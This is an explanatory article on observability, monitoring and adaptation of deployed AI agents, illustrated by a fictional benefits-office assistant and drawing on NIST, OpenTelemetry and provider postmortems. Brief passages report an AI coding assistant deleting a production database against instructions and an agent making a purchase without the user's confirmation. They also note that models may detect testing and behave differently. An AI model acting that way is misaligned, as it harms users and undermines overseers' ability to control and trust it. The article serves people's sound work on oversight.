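# Observability and adaptation as safety practices for AI systems in companies and government

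## What do observability and adaptation mean for an AI system in use?

Observability and adaptation are two practices for keeping an AI system under control once people depend on it. Observability is the ability to work out what the system is doing, and why, from the records it produces as it runs. Adaptation is the ability to respond by restricting the system, correcting it, returning it to an earlier version or switching it off. Both ideas began outside AI. Observability comes from the mathematics of control around 1960, and the best-known form of adaptation comes from research on self-managing computers in the early 2000s.

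An AI system consists of a model and the software, data, tools and people around it, and a fault can start in any of them. The provider is the organisation that develops or supplies the model or the system. The deployer is the company or public agency that uses it in its own work. An agent is an AI system that takes several steps and uses tools, such as a database search, to complete a task.

This example uses a fictional benefits office and invented figures. The office's staff run an assistant, an AI agent that reads claimants' documents, queries a case database, drafts decisions, and changes payments once a caseworker approves. It handles 100,000 cases a month, or nearly 5,000 each working day. The office rents the underlying language model from a provider, so the office is the deployer.

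Suppose the assistant has a fault. Some claimants have two records in the case database because they moved house and nobody closed the old record. For these people, the assistant sometimes reads the old one and drafts a refusal based on last year's income. The letter reads well and the servers are running normally. The caseworker, who has forty more drafts to get through before lunch, approves the letter.

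### Observability in control theory

The term "observability" goes back to 1960, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* what information an operator needs to control a machine. His examples were a car, an aeroplane and a chemical reactor. Each has inputs the operator can change, such as a car's accelerator and steering wheel, and outputs the operator can measure, such as the car's speed. Each also has a state, which is the smallest set of numbers needed at one moment to predict how the machine will behave afterwards. The operator often cannot measure the state directly. Kalman called a system completely observable if measuring its outputs over a finite period is enough to determine the whole state exactly.

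A car on a straight road is a simple example. Its state is its position *p* and speed *v*. If nobody touches the pedals and we ignore friction, after one second the position is *p + v* and the speed is still *v*. If the operator measures position, the first reading is *p* and the second is *p + v*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the speed, so two readings are enough to recover the whole state. If the operator can read only the speedometer, every reading is *v*, and the operator can't work out the position because two cars a kilometre apart at the same speed would always produce identical readings.

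In Kalman's general test, the state consists of *n* numbers and each reading supplies one equation about them. The system is observable if and only if *n* successive readings supply *n* independent equations. The speedometer supplies the same equation every time, so a year of readings is no better than one, and only a different instrument would help. Gilbert (1963) noted the practical consequence that an unobservable system can behave in ways that nobody can determine from the available outputs.

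Kalman paired observability with controllability, the ability to bring a system from any state to the desired one in finite time. He proved that a system is controllable exactly when a second system, called its dual, is observable. But a single system can have one property without the other. For example, a car passenger may have a clear view of the road but no pedals to control the car.

His theorems cover linear systems whose equations the engineer knows. Nobody has such equations for a language model, so nobody can prove by calculation that an AI system is observable. Operators can still ask the question behind the theorems: which differences inside the system do not show in its outputs? If the benefits office keeps only the final letters, it may be unable to tell an assistant that read the wrong record from one that read the right record and reasoned badly, and keeping more letters would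 not help.

### Observability and monitoring in software

The software engineers Charity Majors, Liz Fong-Jones and George Miranda adapted Kalman's term in *What Is Observability?*, the first chapter of their O'Reilly handbook *Observability Engineering*. They call a system observable to the degree that its engineers can understand any state it gets into, including states nobody has seen before. They also require that the engineers can do this without writing new code, because needing new code implies that somebody had to know beforehand what to look for.

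That condition separates observability from monitoring. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, guidance from a research programme on software teams, describes monitoring as gathering predefined sets of metrics or logs, and observability as exploring "properties and patterns not defined in advance".

In the benefits office, a monitor might raise an alarm whenever caseworkers reject more than 8% of a day's drafts. Someone anticipated that problem and set the alarm for it. The alarm doesn't go off when duplicate records cause faulty refusals, because the caseworkers are approving those drafts. Then a welfare adviser complains on behalf of six clients. If the office has kept enough detail, its staff can compare those six cases with six sound ones and find that all the bad ones involved two database records. They can then search the whole month for the same pattern, even though nobody had set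 an alarm for duplicate records.

The O'Reilly chapter calls traditional monitoring "catastrophically ineffective" for understanding modern systems. That is too strong, because with 5,000 cases a day, staff need some alarm to know where to start looking. The authors also acknowledge that they sell observability tools. DORA asks teams to have both monitoring and observability.

A more serious disagreement is over what "observability" means. Many vendors treat it as having three kinds of data, the "three pillars" of logs, metrics and traces. *What is AI observability?*, an IBM explainer by Robertson and Kosinski (2025), comes close to this view. It defines AI observability as the ability to understand AI systems "by monitoring their unique telemetry data", which conflates observability with monitoring. Majors had already objected in a 2020 blog post, *Observability is a Many-Splendored Definition*,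 that the three are "just data types". The example of Kalman's car supports her objection, since an organisation can store large amounts of all three and still lack the measurement it needs to tell two states apart. It still needs data, though, and these are the kinds it will have.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats much of the software industry uses, defines the three main kinds.

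A log is a timestamped message about one event, such as this one from the benefits office: "09:14:07, case database returned 2 records for claim 58213."

A metric is a number that sums up many events over a period: caseworkers rejected 4.1% of drafts on Tuesday.

A trace is the linked record of every step the system took to handle one request, and each step is called a span. The trace for claim 58213 has seven spans: the assistant reads the application form, reads a payslip, queries the database, calls the model, drafts a refusal, receives the caseworker's approval and stops the payment.

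The log line alone looks harmless, and 4.1% is normal for a Tuesday. The trace can reveal the fault if its spans record enough detail. In this case, the database returned two records, the model received the older one, and that led to the refusal. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a governance platform for AI systems, uses traces to join separate logs and metrics into a time-ordered account of an agent's steps. It also claims that observability provides "immutable ground truth", which is a mistake because a trace contains only what someone wrote code to emit. Even a complete and tamper-proof trace of claim 58213 would record the refusal without marking it as wrong.

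*Agent System Operations* (2026) explains why agents need fuller traces than ordinary software. Conventional services call one another through fixed interfaces, so the interfaces and the path of a request explain most of what happened. In an agent, the model generates the inputs and outputs of each step as it runs, so the trace has to capture them too. The office's trace must therefore include the wording of the database query and the text of the record that came back, as well as the fact that a query took place. Recording standards now specify fields for much of this.

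Telemetry alone does not capture some of what an operator most wants to know. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the basket when the customer clicks. AI systems routinely fail this way. Robertson and Kosinski name token usage (the amount of text a model processes), drift and response quality as the core data of AI observability. Software can count tokens by itself, but response quality requires judgement, and Robertson and Kosinski concede that checking factual accuracy often takes outside validation and human oversight.

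*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) divides telemetry into five layers by depth: the model's internal activations, its stated confidence in its answers, its visible behaviour (written reasoning, tool calls and outputs), the summaries that operations staff work from, and the tracing of the underlying infrastructure. The first layer requires direct access to the model's internals, so an office that rents its model will normally have only the other four.

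### Adaptation as the second half of a loop

IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess set out the loop in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). IBM had warned in 2001 that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair by hand, and the article proposed systems that would manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. Each component would have a software manager that monitors the component and its surroundings, analyses the results, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at every step. The cycle then repeats, so the next round of monitoring covers the effects of the last change.

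Their main example is an upgrade that adds five new software modules to an accounting system. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately returns to its old version, which limits the damage before anyone knows the cause. A diagnostic component then analyzes the log files and the dependencies between modules, concludes that one of the three is the cause, and sends a report to a programmer.

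The benefits office can run the same loop with people doing most of the work. Staff monitor complaints and rejected drafts, then analyse the bad refusals and find the duplicate records. They plan a stopgap for today and a proper repair for later. They act by barring the assistant from drafting any refusal where the database returns two records, and afterwards they check whether wrongful refusals have stopped. In this sense, operators adapt the system, although they may hand parts of the work to software, and the model need not learn anything.

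At least six things are open to change:

- the model version, which the office can roll back for as long as the provider still offers the old one
- the prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives with every case
- permissions, for instance by letting the assistant draft decisions but not touch payments
- data sources, here by closing the stale records
- thresholds, such as the confidence score below which a case goes to a person
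- the degree of human review, from a sample of refusals up to every one

Some operators use adaptive control, which tightens or loosens such settings automatically as monitoring results come in. Kephart and Chess expected software to gather information for administrators first, then suggest actions, and only later take lower-level decisions itself, as people came to trust it. Their article set out a research programme and contains no measurements from a working system. They also warned that people would still choose the goals, and that automation would greatly magnify any error in choosing them. If the benefits office told an automatic loop to minimise rejected drafts, the loop could meet that goal by sending every draft to the caseworkers who reject least.

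### NIST's definition and its six categories

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as NIST AI 800-4. The report defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", so even a pilot with two caseworkers counts. It defines "monitoring" as "any type of measurement", possibly continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection.

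NIST uses "monitor" far more broadly than DORA does. Its sense covers the open-ended exploration that software engineers call observability, and would also cover a one-off study of how caseworkers read drafts. An agency that says it "monitors" its AI system in NIST's sense may therefore have a round-the-clock alarm or an annual survey.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column applies them to the invented office.

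| Category | Question | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Are the drafted decisions still correct? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Can every caseworker reach the assistant on a Monday morning? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Do caseworkers understand a draft before they approve it? |
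| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can text hidden in an uploaded document steer the assistant? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does each refusal give the reasons that the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Are eligible people giving up on claiming? |

The report acknowledges that the categories overlap. The last one fits awkwardly with the report's scope, which covers an AI system and the components it directly interacts with but excludes societal indicators.

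How NIST arrived at its six categories affects how much readers can rely on them. Staff began in April 2025 with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories. They also asked three language models to classify the abstracts, adding that about six categories should be enough, and used both results to prepare a draft for discussion. In April and May 2025, NIST held three online workshops, one for federal agencies, one for outside specialists and a larger one for its AI Consortium. The report gives total attendance as over 250, although its counts for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Staff revised the categories based on participants' comments, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into them. The reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025.

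The result is a careful account of what worried practitioners and researchers in mid-2025. It does not survey what organisations do or test whether any kind of monitoring works. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share.

All six categories concern measurement, and none covers what to do with a finding. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who is responsible for resolving an incident and who has the power to act on what monitoring finds.

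## Why is testing before release not enough?

The benefits office will test its assistant before using it on live claims, usually by running it on past cases where the right decision is already known and counting the errors. This removes many faults, but some systems do well in such tests and then fail in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three that looked capable in internal assessments: a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without the user's confirmation.

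### Real cases differ from test cases, and they change

A test set is a sample of past cases. If the office builds it from tidy, closed files, claimants with two database records may be missing. Even a perfect sample goes out of date, because claimants, rules and paperwork change. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how its outputs relate to the correct answers.

In 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital had a severe case of drift in a model it used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, explained in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of sepsis within six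 hours. The hospital's alarm went off at a score of 6.

Then COVID-19 patients arrived, many of them with fevers. Nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model had learned that relationship from earlier patients.

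*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in the third week before and the third week after each system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

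Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these counts do not prove that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Still, the nurses had more alerts than they could use, and no test in 2019 could have included a COVID-19 patient.

Most drift has more ordinary causes than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues give the examples of a hospital switching to a new set of diagnosis codes, a city hospital taking over rural practices, and a celebrity's illness prompting healthy people to come in for check-ups. The benefits office can expect similar changes, such as a large employer redesigning its payslips or a new rule on savings.

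People also change how they use a system. Caseworkers might start asking the assistant about housing grants, which nobody designed it to handle, because it answers faster than the helpline. They might also stop reading its drafts closely. Finlayson and colleagues cite a system for reading mammograms that made radiologists worse at spotting disease because they relied on it too much. Testing the software alone would miss this problem, which arises when radiologists use it.

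### The same request can produce different answers

Ordinary software normally gives the same output for the same input, so one successful test of a case is usually enough for that case. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

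Even at temperature zero, a model can answer the same request differently. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

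A model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A busy server therefore calculates slightly different probabilities from a quiet one. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer depends on which token is chosen.

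Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. An office that rents its model can't make this change itself.

Some variation in a model's answers is harmless, such as "New York City" in place of "Queens", but some turns right answers into wrong ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. Given several tries, the 18 models tested could solve nearly all of them. But their answers were substantially inconsistent between repeated runs and between variants of a question, mostly on questions that depended on basic visual perception.

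Rabanser and colleagues propose a way to score consistency. They run each task many times and calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. At *p* = 0.9, the score is 0.64. They tested 15 models and found that reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, had improved much less than accuracy. If the benefits office's assistant gets a claim right nine times in ten, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time. Ten runs of the same claim would expose it about 65% of the time, at ten times the cost.

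### What 1,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose the office runs 1,000 test cases and finds no errors. It is tempting to conclude that the error rate is zero or close to it. To see how high the rate could still be, call the true rate *p*. The chance that one case comes out clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to keep any value of *p* that would give a clean run at least 5% of the time. The largest such value solves

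(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), so setting it equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3. If a system makes no errors in *n* tests, the upper 95% bound on its error rate is therefore about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths, for any series of more than 30 patients.

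After 1,000 tests with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3%. The office handles 100,000 cases a month, so that result is still compatible with 300 errors a month. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the office can't tell from the tests. If the assistant got 100 cases a month wrong, a set of 1,000 tests would still show no errors 37% of the time.

Running more tests lowers the bound slowly. To bring it down to one bad case a month, the office would need 300,000 tests without a failure, which is as many cases as it handles in three months. If a caseworker needed five minutes to check each result, checking them all would take one person about 15 years.

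The rule also assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same population as the real ones, so a thousand variations on twenty old files do not count as a thousand tests. If the test set contains no duplicate records, the result does not show how the system handles claimants who have them, however many cases the office runs. Rao and colleagues also note that models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

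### Providers change the models they host

All of this would apply even to a system that never changed after the test, but a rented model may change. The provider can replace the model while keeping its name, or alter the standing instructions, the safety filters or the software that assigns requests to servers.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. One of them, DeepSeek, put ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded those releases publicly, but a deployer that tested under that name and did not read the notes would have been unknowingly running a different model within months. All nine providers also offer versioned names, such as dated ones, which are safer. But none of them publishes anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model it serves is the one in its published safety evaluations. Providers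 also eventually withdraw old versions, so a deployer that uses a fixed version will still have to change models later.

A model can change without notice after it has been tested. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly one-letter requests to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for over four months. They identified 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers from shifts in the returned probabilities, or roughly one change per endpoint every 14 months. They could not confirm the changes, and their method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Two of the providers they asked would not share details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. They found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

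Many such changes will be harmless or improvements, but others cause problems by making a system slightly worse without breaking it. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, gives the example of a travel assistant told to list non-stop flights first. After a quiet update, it occasionally fails to do so. The software reports no error, and weeks pass before anyone notices the pattern.

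### Two postmortems from Anthropic

A provider can also accidentally degrade a model's output without changing the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that serve Claude, its family of models.

| Fault | Effect | How long it ran | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August until a fix on 4 September, which took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
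| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
| Compiler bug | The software could lose the most probable next token | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | Not given |

The first fault affected some users much more than the 0.8% figure suggests. Once a request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. For customers using Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud, misrouting peaked at only 0.18%. The fault could therefore have affected two deployers quite differently, even if they used the same model in the same week.

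Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to a small group first, but these checks missed the faults. It gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the scores barely changed. The evaluations were also noisy, which made a small decline hard to tell from chance. The compiler bug was intermittent, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An earlier workaround had hidden that bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

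Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. Anthropic did not immediately connect the jump to the change.

Something similar happened in spring 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced two months of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

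- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short, which hurt the quality of its code. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

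The first was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic had explained to users, so testing was unlikely to stop it. The second got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's own staff using the product. The third followed weeks of internal testing that had shown no decline.

In both years, complaints from users alerted the company. The benefits office can't count on its users to notice a problem. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with a model directly, but that in automated pipelines it goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". Caseworkers who approve forty drafts in a morning are somewhere between these two cases, so they may miss a drop that someone working directly with the model would notice.

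### Would better testing be the better investment?

One could read the same postmortems as an argument for better tests. Testing can catch a fault before it hurts a claimant, whereas monitoring often catches it only after somebody has received the wrong letter. Repairs are also usually cheaper before thousands of decisions depend on the system. Software engineers call moving quality checks earlier in the process "shifting left".

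The 2026 case supports this view. When Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations on the instruction to be brief, one showed a 3% drop, and the company could have run that evaluation before release. It also gave the code containing the deletion bug to its newer model, Opus 4.7, which found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to those instructions.

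Better statistics can also get more out of a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, instead of recording only whether it did so once. This lets them detect risky questions that a single run would usually miss, such as one with a 1% chance of a bad answer. They take the ten riskiest questions, fit a line to how the risk grows as the number of questions increases, and extend the line to the scale of real use. From 900 questions they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is a big improvement on knowing only that a small test found no failures, but an error of that size could still mean 300 wrongful refusals a month when the forecast was 30.

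The method also requires the test questions to come from the same distribution as the real ones, and more testing can't guarantee that. The Michigan hospital could not have learned about COVID-19 from more testing in 2019, and a deployer could not have tested in July 2025 for a server change that its provider made at the end of August. Testing should come first, and if the office is releasing changes that a broader test would have stopped, it should spend more on testing. Monitoring is for faults that arise later and for those that were present all along but too rare to appear in tests.

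Monitoring also improves the tests. Rao and colleagues describe using findings from real use in testing before the next release. Once the benefits office has found its wrongful refusals, it can add cases of claimants with two records to its test set and run each case several times. It should rerun the set on a schedule as well as before its own releases, as *AI Assurance* recommends, because the provider may change the model even if the office has changed nothing.

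## What does an AI system have to record?

Some faults in a benefits office's software are too rare to appear in tests, so they reach claimants. The office then has to work out what happened from whatever the software recorded at the time, because nobody can go back and record more.

### The trace of one case

In claim 58213, the assistant read an out-of-date record and drafted a refusal. A tracing tool might divide the case into these seven spans (the times are invented):

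1. 09:14:02, agent invoked. A caseworker opens the claim and the office's software starts the assistant.
2. 09:14:03, document retrieved. The assistant fetches the application form and a payslip.
3. 09:14:04, model called. The software sends the standing instructions and the documents to the provider's model, which replies with a request to search the case database.
4. 09:14:07, database queried. The database returns two records, and the software passes on only the older one.
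5. 09:14:08, draft written. The software calls the model again with everything so far, and the model writes a refusal.
6. 10:52:40, caseworker approves.
7. 10:52:41, payment changed. The software stops the claimant's payment.

Each span records the trace's identifier, its own identifier, its start and end times, and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. The parent identifiers link the spans into a tree. Here the agent's span is the root, and the other six branch from it. If the assistant handed the payslip to a second agent, that agent's steps would form a smaller branch. Staff can use the tree to see which step led to which, even when several ran at once.

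The approval comes 98 minutes after the draft and happens in a different program. The office's engineers therefore have to store the trace identifier with the draft and pass it to the approval screen and the payment system. If they don't, the approval starts a new trace, and nothing connects the stopped payment to the record that caused it.

### The OpenTelemetry fields

One tool might record the model in a field called "model" and another in a field called "engine", which makes their traces hard to search together. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions that standardize the names. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, document retrieval and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. Each field is required, required under some condition, recommended, or opt-in. Software leaves out opt-in fields unless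 the operator asks for them.

Only the operation and the provider are always required on a model call or an agent's span, and only the operation on a tool call. The table gives the main fields for three of the seven kinds of span, with invented values. A dash means the conventions list no such field for that kind of span.

| Field | Agent invoked | Model called | Database queried |
|---|---|---|---|
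| Operation | `invoke_agent` | `chat` | `execute_tool` |
| Provider | the provider's name | the provider's name | – |
| Agent name and version | benefits-assistant, 3.2 | – | – |
| Conversation | claim-58213 | claim-58213 | – |
| Model requested | model-x | model-x | – |
| Model that responded | model-x-2026-08 | model-x-2026-08 | – |
| Tokens in and out | 14,000 and 1,000 | 6,000 and 200 | – |
| Tool name | – | – | search_cases |
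| Opt-in content | messages | instructions and messages | query and result |

The database span has no field for the agent or the model, so an investigator has to follow the tree up to the root to learn that version 3.2 of the assistant ran the query.

The conventions record the requested model separately from the model that responded because a provider can serve different versions under one name. If the provider reports the exact version, the office can see when it changes. However, the field for the responding model is only recommended, and it would not reveal a fault in the provider's servers like the ones Anthropic had in 2025. The response identifier is more useful for such faults because the office can quote it when asking the provider about a particular request.

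The provider field can be wrong. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a tracing tool may record "openai" for a model that somebody else runs. OpenTelemetry asks only that the field reflect the best information available to the tool.

When an operation ends in an error, software must also record the type of error. No operation in claim 58213 ended in an error, so all seven spans look normal.

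### Prompts and outputs are off by default

With the default settings, the trace of claim 58213 would show that the assistant searched the database, how long the search took and how many tokens the model used. It would not contain the query, the record the search returned, the instructions, the documents or the draft, so nobody could use it to find the fault.

OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because it is often sensitive and large. Storing it costs money, regulations may restrict it, and the engineers who maintain a system may have no right to read its users' data. Operators have three options:

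- record no content, which is the default
- put the content on the spans, which suits testing before release
- keep the content in a separate store and put a reference to it on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends in production when volumes are large or the data is sensitive

The benefits office should choose the separate store, because an engineer can then study slow searches without reading anyone's income. The office still has to decide who may open the store. As of April 2026, the conventions had no common format for the references, only a note that one should be written, so the office might have to convert them all if it moved to another vendor's tool.

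### A standard that is still changing

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry marked these conventions "Development", its label for definitions that may still change. OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for them on 5 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). According to Wang (2026), who writes for the software vendor TrueFoundry, the project moved the conventions there in June so they could change on their own schedule. They were still marked "Development" on 21 August and had no official release.

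OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* registry has already replaced the name `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and "prompt tokens" with "input tokens". A search for an old name misses traces that use the new one, without any warning. OpenTelemetry asked existing tools to keep emitting the version of the names they already used unless the operator switches, so an office with two tools may collect both names for the same thing.

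Wang recommends adopting the conventions and keeping track of the version. This seems right, because otherwise each office would invent its own names, and those would change too. But adding these records to each new software framework takes "substantial engineering time", according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing a team of AI agents on this work, with engineers reviewing the results.

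### What an investigator needs beyond telemetry

Ordinary telemetry helps engineers find out why a request was slow or failed. Someone investigating a wrongful refusal also needs to know who was responsible and whether the decision followed the rules. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists what an audit record should contain according to compliance guidance: the agent's identity, the human who authorised it, the data it accessed and how sensitive they were, the operation, the outcome of any policy check, and a timestamp that nobody can alter unnoticed.

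The OpenTelemetry fields cover only part of that list. In the benefits office, four gaps would matter most:

- The version of the policy in force. If the savings limit changed on 1 October, an investigator in December needs to know which limit the assistant applied on 30 September. The same goes for the rules that decide which tools it may use.
- The authority under which the agent acted. The payment system may record only that "benefits-assistant" stopped a payment. The investigator needs the caseworker's name and the permission that let the assistant act for them.
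- The exact text retrieved. Even when an operator opts in, the conventions expect only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. If somebody has since corrected the document, the identifier leads to the corrected version.
- What the human approver saw. A span that contains only "approved" cannot distinguish a caseworker who ignored a warning about two records from one whose screen never displayed it.

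OpenTelemetry's list of operations doesn't include human approval, so the office has to design that span itself. The span could store the version of the screen's layout and the data that filled it, so that staff can rebuild the page. It could also record how long the caseworker had the draft open, since a time as short as four seconds could suggest that they didn't read it carefully.

Engineers can add all of this to a span as extra fields, but they have to do it when the event happens, rather than assemble the record after the whole task is complete. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* also stresses this point. If the software waits until the task ends, a clerk may have already closed the old database record, and the software will never write the record for a task that crashes halfway.

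### What AgentTrace adds

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that collects much of this without changes to the agent's own code. It divides an agent's activity into three "surfaces":

- operational: each function the agent's software runs, with a summary of its inputs and result, and how long it took
- cognitive: the prompts, the model's answers, and its written plans and reasoning where the provider returns them
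- contextual: the agent's dealings with outside systems such as websites, databases and files

The package records the operational surface by wrapping each of the agent's public functions in a second function, which logs the start, runs the original, and logs the result or error. It records the contextual surface with OpenTelemetry's existing tools, which attach to common software libraries. All three kinds of record share identifiers and timestamps, so staff can place a line of the model's reasoning next to the database query that followed it.

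This would help with claim 58213, because the contextual record of a database query includes the number of rows returned. The trace would show 2 rows for this claim, where most claims have 1, and staff could search the whole month's traces for queries that returned 2.

The package would not be enough for a full investigation. It often stores summaries of queries and responses, and a summary may omit the date that distinguishes last year's record from this year's. Its schema has no field for the policy version, the agent's authority or what the approver saw on screen. The reasoning it saves is also text generated by the model, and can leave out what determined the answer.

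AlSayyad and colleagues claim "minimal overhead" but report no experiments, so their work doesn't show how much the package slows an agent or how many events it misses. They also designed the package so that the agent always keeps running when a record can't be written. That is sensible for finding bugs but risky for a system that can stop somebody's benefit payments.

### Logs scattered across several systems

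At least five systems handle claim 58213: the document store, the office's own software, the provider's servers, the case database and the payment system. Each system keeps its own logs and may be run by a different team. Rao and colleagues list "fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure" among the barriers to monitoring AI systems. They base this on workshop comments and three earlier publications, but the problem also follows from how people build AI systems.

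Mismatched clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. If the payment system's clock runs three seconds slow, its log will show the payment being stopped before the caseworker approved it, as if the assistant had acted without approval. The parent identifiers in a trace give the right order regardless of the clocks, but only if every system passes them on. If the payment system belongs to another agency and drops them, staff have to match its entries by claim number and approximate time.

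Recording is harder when several agents work at once. Rao and colleagues cite Biswas, who notes that messages take time to travel, so nobody can record the state of every agent at the same instant. A trace can still show what each agent had received before it acted, which is usually what an investigator needs.

### Which traces to keep

Large systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. The simplest method is head sampling, in which the software decides at the start of each request whether to keep its trace, for example by choosing 5% of requests at random. This saves money because the software never has to collect traces for the other 95%.

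The software decides whether to keep a record of a model call before anything has gone wrong. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that a tool should supply early enough to guide that decision: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these fields indicates whether the answer will be correct.

Suppose the office used 5% head sampling when the welfare adviser complained about six wrongful refusals. The chance that it had kept none of the six traces, leaving its staff with none to examine, is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

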